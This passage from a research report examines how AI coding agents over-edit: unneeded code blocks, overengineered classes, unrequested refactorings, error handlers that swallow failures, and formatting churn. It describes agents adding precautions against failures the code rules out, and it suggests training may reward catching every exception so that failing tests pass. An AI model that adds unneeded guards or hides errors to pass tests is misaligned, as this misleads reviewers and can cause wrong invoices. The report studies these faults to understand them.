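On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' code had an average necessity precision of 0.887, against 0.864 for the developers' code. Eleven of the 18 models scored higher than the developers, three scored lower, and four showed no clear difference. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers, but when the researchers compared patches for the same tasks, the developers led by half a point, which is effectively a tie.

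An average of 0.887 means that about 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, when a patch with one block counts as much as a patch with ten. Pooling the blocks from all the patches raises the agents' share to about 26%, still below the 33% for developers. A team that merges many agent patches would therefore accumulate unneeded code faster than the 11% suggests.

Most of this code changes how the program behaves. Goel and colleagues had a language model write small scripts, called behavioural probes, that ran the program on extra inputs with and without each unneeded block. The output changed in 89% of cases, for example because the block raised or suppressed an error. The shop's input check is one such block.

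Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in older agents, using the technique that inspired these probes. They generated tests to compare each passing patch with the developers' patch, and found differences in 29.6% of passing patches. They then examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. In 27.3% the difference came from something extra that the agent had done, and in only 5.2% from something it had left out. In one patch to the web framework Django, the agent fixed the bug but also repeated a nearby line, which put duplicate items in a list, and the patch still passed the benchmark's tests.

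### When agents wrote it

Before the main study, Goel and colleagues recorded their hypothesis that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging, like two of the blocks in the `parse_date` example. They set 40% as the threshold for supporting it. The actual share was 4%, or 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making the fix and another 11% while revising it. Including test edits raises the debugging share to 26%, but nearly all of those test edits are regression tests that the agent wrote before the fix, and a project may want to keep them.

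A language model assigned these labels, and no person checked them. A second model agreed with it on 84% of a large sample, and using the second model's labels for their most common disagreement would have made the debugging share even smaller. The finding seems reliable for finished patches in Copilot CLI. It suggests that agents include most unneeded code as part of the intended solution, so telling an agent to delete its debugging code would remove very little of it.

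### Differences between models

The models differ more from one another than the average agent differs from the developers. These are some of the results for code blocks:

| Author of the patch | SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved | Necessity precision | DeepSWE, tasks solved | Necessity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 21.2% | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 0.929 | 56.6% | 0.821 |
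| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| Developers | | 0.864 | | 0.785 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | 65.5% | 0.748 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solve almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini leaves 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet leaves 0.34. Three models do worse than the developers, and all three are versions of Gemini Flash. They still do worse when the researchers adjust for which tasks each model solved or weight the blocks by length.

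GPT-5.6 Luna has the highest score on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT models had some of the largest excess edits in the single-function experiments. Those experiments tested earlier GPT models, so OpenAI may have improved the newer ones. The measures also differ, because the SWE-bench score doesn't penalize a model for rewriting faulty lines at length as long as the rewrite forms one necessary block. Nobody has reported both measures for the same models, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

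On SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks a model solves has almost no relation to the necessity of its code (the rank correlation is −0.10, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). On DeepSWE the correlation is −0.59, so models that solve more of the long tasks tend to leave more unneeded code, though with only 17 models this could easily change as new ones appear. Luo and colleagues also found larger patches among the most successful systems on their leaderboard. One guess is that stronger models attempt more of what a feature could plausibly include, which would help them pass demanding tests but also leave more unneeded code.

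### A different oracle reverses the result

The task tests don't check everything a good patch does. Wang and colleagues note that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when fixing the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, 7.8% of the patches that had passed turned out to be wrong. So a block such as the shop's repair to `invoice_month` can be necessary even though no task test fails without it.

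Goel and colleagues used their behavioural probes to check whether such blocks were needed after all. The model that wrote the probes was given the issue and the block, but not the tests or the developers' patch. The researchers ran each probe on the program with the agent's full patch, with that patch minus the block, and with the developers' patch. If removing the block changed the output and the developers' version behaved like the full patch, they reclassified the block as needed.

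This gives sensible results in the shop example. A developer who fixed the dates properly would also have repaired `invoice_month`, so the agent's repair would count as needed. The agent's input check would still count as unneeded, because without it the agent's version would stop on an order without a date, just as the developer's would.

Of the 3,559 probed agent blocks that had seemed unneeded, 35.5% turned out to be needed because the developers had made the same change. For 44.6%, the developers' version behaved like the patch without the block, which means the agent had changed something the developers had left alone. Another 11.5% had no effect on any probe, and the rest gave mixed results or matched neither version.

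With these corrections, agents go from 2.3 points better than the developers to 4.5 points worse. A third rule, which counts a block as needed if removing it changes the program's behaviour in any way, puts the agents slightly ahead again:

| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the task tests | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| Fails the tests, or undoes behaviour the developers' patch also has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
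| Fails the tests, or changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

The reversal comes mostly from the second rule comparing the developers' patch with itself. Any block of theirs that changes behaviour automatically matches the reference and counts as needed. This reclassified 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks as needed. An agent's block has to match a patch written by somebody else, and only 35.5% did. The developers' score is 0.970 under both the second and third rules because the two rules are equivalent for their patches.

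The second rule is therefore biased towards the developers. Herbold and colleagues' labels showed that developers also put unrelated improvements in their bug fixes, and this rule would excuse any that change behaviour. It would also penalise an agent for adding a useful safeguard that the developers hadn't thought of. The third rule treats agents and developers equally, but only by accepting every unrequested change in behaviour, including the shop's input check. The task tests also treat them equally, but count untested parts of a real fix as surplus.

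None of the three rules can show whether agents or developers over-edit more. The probes are more useful for assessing the agents' patches on their own. They found 1,586 blocks that changed behaviour the developers had left unchanged, about one for every four patches. Some of those changes may be improvements, but a reviewer would have to consider each one, and the task tests wouldn't have revealed any of them.

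### Solved tasks, one harness and no human labels

Both studies measure only patches that solved their tasks. If an agent fixes the bug but breaks something else with an unrequested edit, its patch fails and is excluded, so the studies probably miss some of the most harmful over-editing. When Luo and colleagues used a trained model to shorten patches, some that had failed began to pass. Unrequested edits may have caused those failures, although the model may also have corrected the original mistake.

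Goel and colleagues ran nearly all their experiments in Copilot CLI. They work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so they were partly evaluating their own company's product. They also compared smaller sets of patches from Claude Code, Codex CLI and two other Copilot agents, and the average necessity precision hardly changed. This suggests that the choice among current harnesses from large companies has little effect on the measure, but the leaderboard systems varied far more in design and patch size.

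No reviewer has confirmed that people would want to remove the blocks the method flags as unneeded. As a partial check, the researchers tested how well the method's labels identified code outside the functions that the developers had edited. The labels did this better than block size, but only 43% of the flagged blocks were outside those functions. The rest were in functions that the developers had also changed, where it is harder to tell an unneeded edit from a different way of fixing the bug. The researchers have prepared 80 blocks for people to label but haven't reported any human labels.

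Reviewers might well disagree about those blocks. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI research organisation METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review patches without knowing who had written them. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their projects had merged before the study. Even after METR adjusted for that strictness, about half of the agents' patches that passed SWE-bench would not have been merged. Maintainers could give poor code quality as a reason for rejection, but that category combined verbose code with breaches of the project's style, so the study doesn't show how many rejections were due to unrequested edits.

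## Extra abstractions, options, files and refactorings

Counting lines or reverting blocks does little to identify unneeded code when a patch creates something new. Under necessity precision, for instance, a whole new file counts as needed if the task needs any of it. Somebody has to read the code to find the surplus.

### One function or four classes

In another invented example, the shop starts charging for delivery. The user types: "Write a function for the delivery charge. It's 4 euros, and free from 50 euros." Two lines are enough:

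```python
def delivery_charge(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 4
```

An agent might instead create the file below, along with a README, a page that explains the code to newcomers:

```python
import math
from abc import ABC, abstractmethod
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass
class ChargeSettings:
    fee: float = 4
    free_from: float = 50
    currency: str = "EUR"
    round_up: bool = False

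class ChargePolicy(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def charge(self, total): ...

class StandardChargePolicy(ChargePolicy):
    def __init__(self, settings):
        self.settings = settings

    def charge(self, total):
        s = self.settings
        fee = 0 if total >= s.free_from else s.fee
        return math.ceil(fee) if s.round_up else fee

class ChargePolicyFactory:
    @staticmethod
    def create(kind="standard", settings=None):
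        if kind == "standard":
            return StandardChargePolicy(settings or ChargeSettings())
        raise ValueError(kind)
```

Both versions give the same charge, but the second is overengineered, meaning it has more structure than the task needs. `ChargePolicy` is an interface, a list of what any charging rule must be able to do, but the shop has only one rule. `ChargePolicyFactory` is a factory, code that only creates other objects, and it can create only one kind. `ChargeSettings` holds the two numbers from the request and two options that nobody asked for.

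| Addition | What it costs later |
|---|---|
| Interface and factory | A programmer who wants to know the charge has four class names to learn instead of one function |
| `round_up` | Somebody has to test the charge with rounding on and off, though the shop never rounds |
| `currency` | No code reads it, so a programmer who sets it to pounds still gets a charge of 4 |
| README | It repeats both numbers, and becomes wrong if the shop raises the charge and forgets to update it |

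The short function has two paths to test, one for orders below 50 euros and one for the rest. The long version has seven. One is the error for an unknown kind of rule. Two are for small and large orders under the default settings, which never round. The other four are for small and large orders under custom settings, each with rounding on or off.

Surplus structure can also be much smaller. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant, criticizes variables assigned only to be returned on the next line, and constants moved to a configuration file although they are used in only one place. These are the developer's impressions, not measurements, but they are consistent with Anthropic's own warning that some Claude models overengineer.

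### Where the same code would be good practice

A company that sells billing software to 300 retailers might want all four classes. Each retailer could add its own delivery rules through the interface, and could change the fee in the settings without a programmer. The README would help programmers outside the company.

The surrounding code matters too. If the shop's repository already had a `TaxPolicy` and a `DiscountPolicy`, each with its own factory, a plain function would be inconsistent with them, and a reviewer might ask for a class. If the charge came from a courier's website, an interface would let the tests use a fake courier and run without a network connection.

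An agent can search the repository for existing policies and couriers, but it can't learn there that the owner is about to sign a contract with a second courier. Anyone who judges the patch later, whether a researcher or another model, lacks the same information, so the label "unnecessary" in the studies below is often partly a guess.

### What the extra length consists of

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* used two language models to judge why agents' successful patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks were longer than the developers' patches. The models could give several reasons for one patch. Both found verbose code in around 60% of the longer patches, changes beyond the request in 50% to 65%, excess documentation in 20% to 30%, and overengineering in only about 10%.

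That last figure is probably too low for requests like the shop's, because the comparison leaves out new files such as the delivery file, and the benchmark is mostly repairs to existing code. The figure for changes beyond the request may be too high, because the judges had to assume that the developers' patch was ideal. They could count a change to any function the developers hadn't touched, which would penalise a sound repair made in a different place.

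A programmer writing on the blog of LogRocket, a company that makes monitoring software for web applications, wrote a user registration feature by hand and then had Claude Code build it from the same specification. The handwritten version had 29 lines and Claude Code's had 186. The second task was to add error handling to a 16-line function. The programmer added 10 lines and Claude Code added 272.

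The author estimated the review time for the registration feature at 8 to 12 minutes for Claude Code's version and about 3 for the other. The extra time was spent deciding whether each part was needed, not finding mistakes. This is one person's comparison of two tasks, each started in a fresh directory with no existing style to follow, so the ratios aren't estimates of how much agents usually add.

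The article also credits the agent with covering inputs the author hadn't considered, such as names with apostrophes. But the name check shown in the article accepts only unaccented English letters, spaces, apostrophes and hyphens, so it would reject a customer called Zoë, whom the author's simpler version would have registered. A reviewer who saw only that the agent had been thorough could easily miss this.

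### Refactorings mixed into other work

*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2026) opens with a real pull request in which an agent was supposed to delete three lines of unused code but restructured 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another, the task was to raise a time limit in an unreliable test, and the developers had to tell the agent to keep its changes to the "absolute minimum".

The study's own results are less alarming. It covers 3,691 patches for 128 Java issues, generated by three harnesses with 12 models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring. The researchers used RefactoringMiner, which compares two versions of Java code and lists the refactorings between them.

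| | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with at least one refactoring | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| Refactorings per patch | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| Most common refactoring | Naming part of an expression as a variable | Moving code into a new method |

Agents refactored less often than developers working on the same issues. In about a quarter of cases, only the developers refactored, while in 10.7% only the agent did. The paper also reports that agents used 73 types of refactoring and developers 46, but it has 29 times as many agent patches as developer patches, so one would expect more variety from the agents.

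The same 12 models averaged 1.19 refactorings per patch in the SWE-agent harness and 0.26 in the OpenHands harness. A developer who wants fewer refactorings may gain as much by changing the harness as by changing the model.

After adjusting for the task, model, harness and patch size, Tian and colleagues found that Java patches with refactorings had 58% lower odds of compiling. A patch that otherwise had an 80% chance of compiling would have about a 63% chance. They found no significant link between refactorings and passing the tests. One possible reason is that many of the patches that didn't compile would have failed the tests anyway. The tests are also imperfect, since 17 of the 128 patches written by developers failed them.

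Refactorings of methods had the worst results, with 78% lower odds of a correct patch. In one example, an agent added a parameter to an existing method instead of writing a second method. The class had to keep the method in its original form, so the project no longer compiled. Refactorings that removed something, such as an unused parameter, were associated with better results on both measures.

Some of the damage came from accidents that RefactoringMiner recorded as refactorings. An agent working on Google's Gson library made the right repair but also pasted an unrelated test class over the top of the file, which the tool listed as moving a class. The link between refactorings and compilation errors may therefore partly reflect botched edits rather than excessive tidying.

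The researchers also used two models to classify whether each of the agents' refactorings was necessary for the issue. DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 46% as unnecessary and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 58% as unnecessary, but the researchers didn't check these results with a large group of people. They also didn't have the models classify the developers' refactorings, so the study can show that agents refactor less than people, but not whether a larger share of the agents' refactorings is unnecessary.

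### Refactorings that pass the tests and still change behaviour

Reviewers usually rely on tests to confirm that a refactoring didn't change behaviour. Suppose an agent tidies `delivery_charge` and changes the free-delivery condition from `total >= 50` to `total > 50`. Tests with orders of 30 and 80 euros still pass, but a customer who spends exactly 50 euros now pays for delivery.

Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often refactoring by LLMs changes a program's behaviour in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*. They asked six models to simplify short Python programs or make them faster, and told them to return the code unchanged if they couldn't do so safely. They then used differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on the same generated inputs and compares the outputs. They used 2,000 inputs for functions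 and 1,000 for whole programs, and counted a single different output as a change in behaviour.

Of the 3,538 refactorings that ran, 933 (26%) changed behaviour. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The existing tests missed 202 of the 933, about 22%. If all the refactorings that preserved behaviour passed the tests, as they should have, then about 7% of those that passed had changed behaviour.

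More tests didn't help much. One collection of problems had about 21 tests for each program and another had 3, yet the tests missed 22% of the changes in each collection. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests run the same parts of the code.

The models were small or old by current standards, and they answered without running anything. A current agent might do better, although in a large repository there is also more behaviour it could change by accident. The true rate in this experiment could be somewhat higher than 26%, because fuzzing can prove that two versions differ but not that they are the same, as *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out. *DIFUZZI* (2026), a public tool, now makes such comparisons easier by automating steps the researchers previously did by hand.

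### Duplicates, deleted functions and new libraries

An agent can overlook a helper that the project already has and write a needless new one. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri et al., 2026) looked for this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project for building agents. For each pull request, a model scored the similarity between any new functions and those already in the project. The highest similarity score per pull request averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people.

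This suggests that agents duplicated more code in that project, but it doesn't show that they did so twice as often. The score depends only on the closest match, so a pull request that adds many functions is more likely to get a high score. Functions can also look alike for good reasons, such as calling the same outside service.

In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) used developers' own decisions, following 12,343 functions that agents had added in 1,664 merged Python pull requests. Only 2.6% of the functions were removed before the merge, but three quarters of the pull requests had no revisions at all. In the rest, 9.9% of the functions were removed, including 3.9% that were removed because somebody deleted the whole file.

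Those figures leave out unnecessary functions that reviewers approved. They include functions that became unnecessary because the plan changed. The deleted functions tended to be longer and have longer names.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that 345 of 26,760 agent pull requests, or 1.3%, added a new outside library, or dependency. The date library in the shop's patch would therefore be an unusual addition. Many of the added libraries were for testing or other development work, and a few pull requests that set up new projects accounted for much of the variety.

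*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) reports about 24,000 dependency additions in the same collection of pull requests, compared with 2,128. It covers more languages and extracts the changes differently. Twist and Zhang found new dependencies in only 9 of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests. That seems very low for a language whose projects often rely on many small packages, so their program may have missed some. Neither study shows whether the added libraries were needed.

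An unnecessary library can also bring in a security problem. Singla and colleagues found that 2.5% of the library versions agents introduced had a publicly known vulnerability at the time, compared with 1.6% of those people introduced, though the agents and people may have been doing different work.

Surplus code can build up when an agent keeps extending its own work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) gives agents a series of new requirements for the same program and compares the results with the histories of 473 human repositories. The agents' verbosity score grew about seven times as fast per step as the human repositories' score, and their structural decay score grew about five times as fast. A step in the benchmark may involve more new work than a step in a repository's history, which would exaggerate the gap.

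Agents may also refactor too little. In *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, the programmer Lawson finds that agents readily add a special case for each bug but are bad at seeing how a simpler design would prevent them all. A rule against unrequested refactoring would not fix such code and could make it worse.

### Why agents add structure

One explanation is that models learned from code written for large, long-lived systems, where interfaces, settings and documentation are often worthwhile. Tian and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for refactorings, since public repositories contain many commits that mix them with bug fixes. Neither idea has been tested directly. Agents refactored much less often than developers, whereas one might expect similar rates if they simply copied developers' habits.

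Another explanation is that training rewards answers that look thorough. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues on chat models trained on human preferences, in which a reward based only on answer length reproduced most of the improvement from that training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, says it is plausible that such training also makes code longer, but notes that nobody had studied the effect on code directly.

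One example from Watanabe and colleagues shows how a training reward could favour surplus code. GPT-4o predicted that developers would keep a certain function, citing its clear names and careful copying of data, but the developers had deleted it. If a model with the same preferences graded answers during training, it would probably give the shop's four classes a good mark.

Training on tests alone wouldn't remove surplus structure. Both versions of the delivery charge pass the same tests, so a reward based only on those tests is the same for two lines as for four classes. Singla and colleagues make this point about needless libraries. The equal reward doesn't explain where the surplus structure came from.

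The best evidence is for the effect of the harness. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares several arrangements of models on the same small Python problems. Arrangements with extra planning and critique roles produced code that was 50% to 130% more complex but passed no more tests. Adding a role that ran the code and reported errors did not have this effect. A model asked to plan or critique can always propose another case to cover, but a successful run gives the model a reason to stop.

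### The case for building ahead

Some extra code turns out to be useful. If the shop starts delivering to another country next month, a programmer with the long version can add a second settings object with that country's fee without changing the existing classes, while one with the two-line function has to rewrite it. Agents have also read far more code than most users, so they may foresee needs that the user would not.

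But building ahead helps only if the guess about the future is right in its details. Suppose the new courier charges by weight. `ChargePolicy` passes only the order's total to each rule, so the shop would have to change the interface and every class that uses it. With the short function, it would change one function and its callers. Agents also weaken the old argument for building ahead, because an agent can add a settings object in a minute once somebody needs it.

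The argument for adding something unrequested is stronger when it would be hard to add later. If a shop stores each order's total without a currency and then begins selling in pounds, nobody may be able to tell which currency each old order was in. An agent that foresees this should ask about the currency before it writes the code that stores the orders.

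## Unrequested fallbacks and swallowed errors

Extra error handling may take only a few lines, but it changes what a program does when something goes wrong, whereas extra classes and options mostly make the program longer.

When a Python program can't carry out an instruction, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, it raises an exception. The exception stops the current function and passes to its caller, then to that function's caller, and so on. If no function handles it, the program stops and prints a message showing where the problem began. To handle an exception, a programmer puts the code that might fail in a `try` block and the response in an `except` block, known as a handler. The response is often a fallback, a substitute result that lets the program continue. A handler swallows an error when it catches the exception and lets the program continue as though nothing had failed.

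### A price of zero

In this invented example, the shop gets its prices from a supplier's online service, which has renamed a field in its replies. The user types: "The price field is now called `unit_price`. Please update `get_price`." The agent makes this change:

```diff
 def get_price(item):
-    reply = price_service.fetch(item)
-    return reply["price"]
+    try:
+        reply = price_service.fetch(item)
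+        return reply["unit_price"]
+    except Exception:
+        return 0.0
```

The new field name completes the task. The agent has also added a handler that catches almost any exception and returns a price of zero. Another function, which the agent didn't touch, uses the result:

```python
def make_invoice(order):
    total = sum(get_price(item) for item in order.items)
    send_invoice(order.customer, total)
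```

Suppose a customer orders a lamp for 40 euros and a bulb for 5, and the program's request to the service about the lamp gets no response.

| | Without the handler | With the handler |
|---|---|---|
| `fetch` | Raises an exception | Raises an exception |
| `get_price` | Stops and passes the exception on | Catches it and returns 0.0 |
| `make_invoice` | Stops before sending anything | Adds 0 for the lamp and 5 for the bulb |
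| The customer | Gets no invoice yet | Gets an invoice for 5 euros |
| The shop | Sees an error that names the failed call | Sees nothing unusual |

The crash is a nuisance, but someone can run the program again once the service is back. The wrong invoice costs the shop 40 euros, and the shop may never find out.

The shop's test replaces the real service with a fake one that always returns 40 for a lamp, so it passes with or without the handler. If the supplier renames the field again, the fake will still use the old name and the test will still pass. The handler would then make every item in the shop free, whereas without it the first real invoice would crash with a message naming the missing field.

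A handler can make a failing test pass. The forum post *beware llms pathological guardrailing* gives a similar function that returns 0 when a database query fails. It points out that this makes the code more likely to pass integration tests, which check several parts of a program together. In the shop, a test that used the real service and checked only that an invoice went out would fail during an outage before the agent's edit and pass after it.

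The post also lists default values for data that should always exist. In Python, `reply.get("unit_price", 0.0)` returns zero if the field is missing. Because this code uses no `try` or `except`, a reviewer who searches the patch for exception handlers would miss it.

### What bulky repairs contained

The experiments on single functions give some idea of how common this kind of code is. Zhu and colleagues had five models repair 2,000 broken functions and examined the 530 passing repairs with an excess edit distance of at least 0.5. These are repairs whose extra edits amount to roughly half the function or more. The researchers sorted them into five categories, and one repair could belong to several:

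| Category | Share | What the model did | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Added broad validation, checks or fallbacks | Had to correct one check on numeric data, but also added parsing for JSON text and handling for lists and single values |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solved the task again instead of patching it | Replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
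| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changed outputs or side effects | Wrote measurements as a single list instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Added polish to plots or reports | Added average lines, a legend and a grid to a plot |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Added backup resources or hardcoded data | Added a built-in list of common words as a backup |

A side effect is anything a function does besides returning a result, such as writing a file. The shop's handler would probably count as both defensive generalization and contract drift, because `get_price` used to either return a price or fail, and now it can return a number that isn't a price.

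A check that rejects bad input with a clear message also counts as defensive generalization, so the 64.2% isn't the share of repairs that swallowed errors. The repair in the table's first row even used exception chaining, which gives the caller more information by attaching the original error to a new one.

The percentage also covers only the largest repairs. Zhu and colleagues later labeled all 8,195 passing repairs, and their figures imply that about a quarter had defensive additions. Repairs no larger than the smallest known fix almost never had them.

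GPT-5.5, rather than a person, designed the categories and labeled every repair, without being shown which model had written it. When it labeled the 530 repairs a second time, its labels were mostly the same. Five models, including GPT-5.5, then independently labeled a sample of 500 repairs. Their labels agreed closely on defensive generalization (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on contract drift (0.40), so the 34.7% is less reliable than the 64.2%. The models may also make the same mistakes about what counts as unnecessary, which their agreement wouldn't reveal.

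GPT-5.5 also wrote 213 of the 530 repairs. Defensive additions appear in 53.0% of the other models' repairs, which implies a share of about 81% for GPT-5.5. It also wrote about 14 of the 17 repairs with a dependency fallback. GPT-5.5 didn't know which repairs were its own, so the most likely explanation is that it adds more of this kind of code than the other four models do. The overall figure of 64.2% may therefore be too high for models in general.

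### Guards against failures that can't happen

The models in that experiment saw one function and couldn't look up whether a failure was possible, but an agent can search the repository. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use what they find there. It has 200 pairs of tasks for 50 open-source repositories. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one fact, which makes a precaution unnecessary in one version and leaves open whether it is needed in the other.

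In a quarter of the pairs, the fact shows that a failure can't occur, so a guard or fallback against it is unnecessary. For example, the program's type rules may already exclude bad input, or calls that might have collided may always run one at a time. Eight models, running in Claude Code or Codex, attempted every task three times. They added such a precaution in 30.2% of runs when the fact was present and 39.2% when it wasn't.

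The evidence therefore made only a small difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the precaution equally often in both versions. With the fact present, the rate ranged from 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 48.7% for Claude Opus 5, the newer and larger model. The tasks include precautions such as backups as well as guards in code, so these rates don't measure exception handling alone.

Agents responded much more strongly when users stated in the request that they had already decided to accept a risk. Unnecessary precautions fell from 54.0% of runs to 19.3% in those pairs. The risks differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that agents give more weight to a fact in the request than to one they have to find in the code. A user who knows that every order has a date may save some reviewing time by saying so.

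A model judged the runs and matched human labels in 96.5% of a sample of 200. Twenty developers also rated successful runs without seeing the model's verdicts. On tasks where the failure couldn't occur, they would have accepted without changes 45% of the results that had an unnecessary precaution and 78% of those that didn't. Unnecessary guards seem to bother the people who have to maintain the code, even though a guard that never runs can't produce a wrong result.

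### Exception handling in agents' commits

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for problems in 302,600 commits that AI coding tools had written or co-written in 6,299 public repositories. They used static analysis, which examines code without running it, on the files before and after each commit, and attributed a problem to the commit if it was on a line the commit had changed. The most common problem was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of the problems in Python code.

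That is about one case for every seven commits, but the cases must be concentrated in a small share of commits, because only 9.1% introduced any problem. The study has no comparison group of human commits, so it can't show that agents do this more than people, and it doesn't record what the users had asked for. A handler can also catch every kind of exception and still report the failure properly, so not every case is a swallowed error.

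A clear example of a swallowed error comes from ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages. Claude Code changed how the program loads a file of saved information and wrapped the loading code in a Python error handler, `except: pass`, that ignores any error. If the file was damaged, the program continued without the information and reported no error. Someone fixed this within hours, but 22.7% of problems of all types were still in the code when Liu and colleagues checked the latest version.

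Tests are unlikely to expose a bad error handler, because they seldom trigger the errors it handles. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents and found that error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested. The share of this code that no test ran reached 86.0% in Java and 81.0% in Python. Passing tests therefore provide little evidence that the handlers work, though low coverage doesn't mean they are wrong.

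Models can also make errors less specific without hiding them. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, often raised a generic exception when a specific one would have let the caller identify the problem. The paper suggests that choosing the right exception requires knowing how the whole application handles errors. A similar lack of context could explain the shop's handler, since an agent that has read only `get_price` doesn't know that the function's result goes straight onto an invoice.

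### The suspicion that training is responsible

Karpathy (2025) wrote on X on 9 October that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" even in extremely unlikely cases. He suspected reinforcement learning was the cause, and said exceptions are a normal part of healthy development. A follow-up showed an agent's absurdly cautious function for dividing one number by another. Because the example was a joke and he said he didn't know what the companies were doing in training, the post is evidence of a common complaint but not of its cause.

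*beware llms pathological guardrailing* states the same theory with more confidence. If training penalizes a model whenever its code crashes or fails a test, the model can avoid some penalties by catching every exception. This is plausible because the shop's handler would turn some failing tests into passing ones. But neither post tests the theory, and models have also seen a lot of exception handling written by people. *CatchAll* (2026), which describes a method for generating handlers, collected 120,000 examples from 3,200 Android repositories.

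### Whether the caller learns of the failure

Many of those handlers are there for a good reason. *CatchAll* sorts their purposes into logging the error, retrying, recovering, returning a value, and raising an exception for the caller. Checks are especially useful where a system receives outside input. If a customer types "two" in the quantity box, the shop's website should ask for a number instead of crashing.

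Anthropic's advice against needless error handling makes an exception for the edges of a system. The price service is also at an edge, so the advice wouldn't clearly forbid the agent's handler. The handler is in a reasonable place, but what `get_price` returns after a failure causes harm. A useful test of any handler is whether the caller still learns that something failed.

| What `get_price` does when the service fails | Does `make_invoice` learn of it? | Result |
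|---|---|---|
| Tries twice more, then lets the exception through | Yes | Short outages do no harm, and long ones stop the program |
| Raises a clearer exception, such as `PriceUnavailable` | Yes | The program stops with a better message |
| Returns `None` | Yes, by accident | The addition crashes, with a message that doesn't mention the service |
| Writes a warning to a log and returns 0.0 | No | The invoice is wrong, and the explanation is in a file that someone may read later |
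| Returns last month's price | No | The invoice may be wrong, and it looks right |

Returning a stored price can be worse than returning zero, because people are more likely to notice an invoice for a free lamp than one with an outdated price. It might still be the right choice if prices rarely change, but the function should then mark the price as old so the caller can decide whether to use it.

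There is a stronger argument for catching errors when a program handles many items at once. If the shop sends 200 invoices overnight, one missing price shouldn't hold up the other 199. The program can achieve this by letting `get_price` fail and catching the exception further up, where the code knows which order it belongs to:

```python
failed = []
for order in orders:
    try:
        make_invoice(order)
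    except PriceUnavailable:
        failed.append(order)
report(failed)
```

If an order is missing a price, no invoice is sent and the order appears in the morning's report. The handler catches only `PriceUnavailable`, so a renamed field would still stop the program, which is what the shop would want if every price were affected.

Some added guards do nothing, such as a check for an empty `order` in a function that never receives one. Goel and colleagues found that 89% of unneeded code blocks changed a program's behaviour on some input, so such guards are probably a minority. The next programmer may still infer from them that empty orders exist. If a later bug produces an empty order, a guard that quietly returns zero will hide the bug.

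The caller doesn't always need to know about an error. If the shop's website can't load its "customers also bought" panel, the page can leave the panel out and still sell the lamp. It should still log the failure, or the panel could be missing for months before anyone notices. But whether a missing result is harmless depends on the business, and an agent can't determine that from the code in `get_price`.

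## Formatting churn, merge conflicts and version history

An agent can reformat the shop's billing file without changing what the program does, so the edit can't cause a wrong invoice the way an added error handler can. It still causes problems, because reviewers, colleagues and Git's history tools all work with lines, and the reformatted lines have changed.

Programmers call such changes churn, but researchers also use the word for code that somebody later rewrites. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found more of this rewriting in agents' code than in people's. Their finding is about how long code lasts, not formatting.

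### How an agent's edit reaches the file

A harness can let the model edit a file in several ways. In the simplest, the model writes out the whole file again and the harness replaces the old version, so changing one line in 300 means reproducing the other 299. With search-and-replace, the model supplies a passage to find and the text to put in its place:

```text
old: s = d.strftime("%d/%m/%Y")
new: s = d.strftime("%Y-%m-%d")
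```

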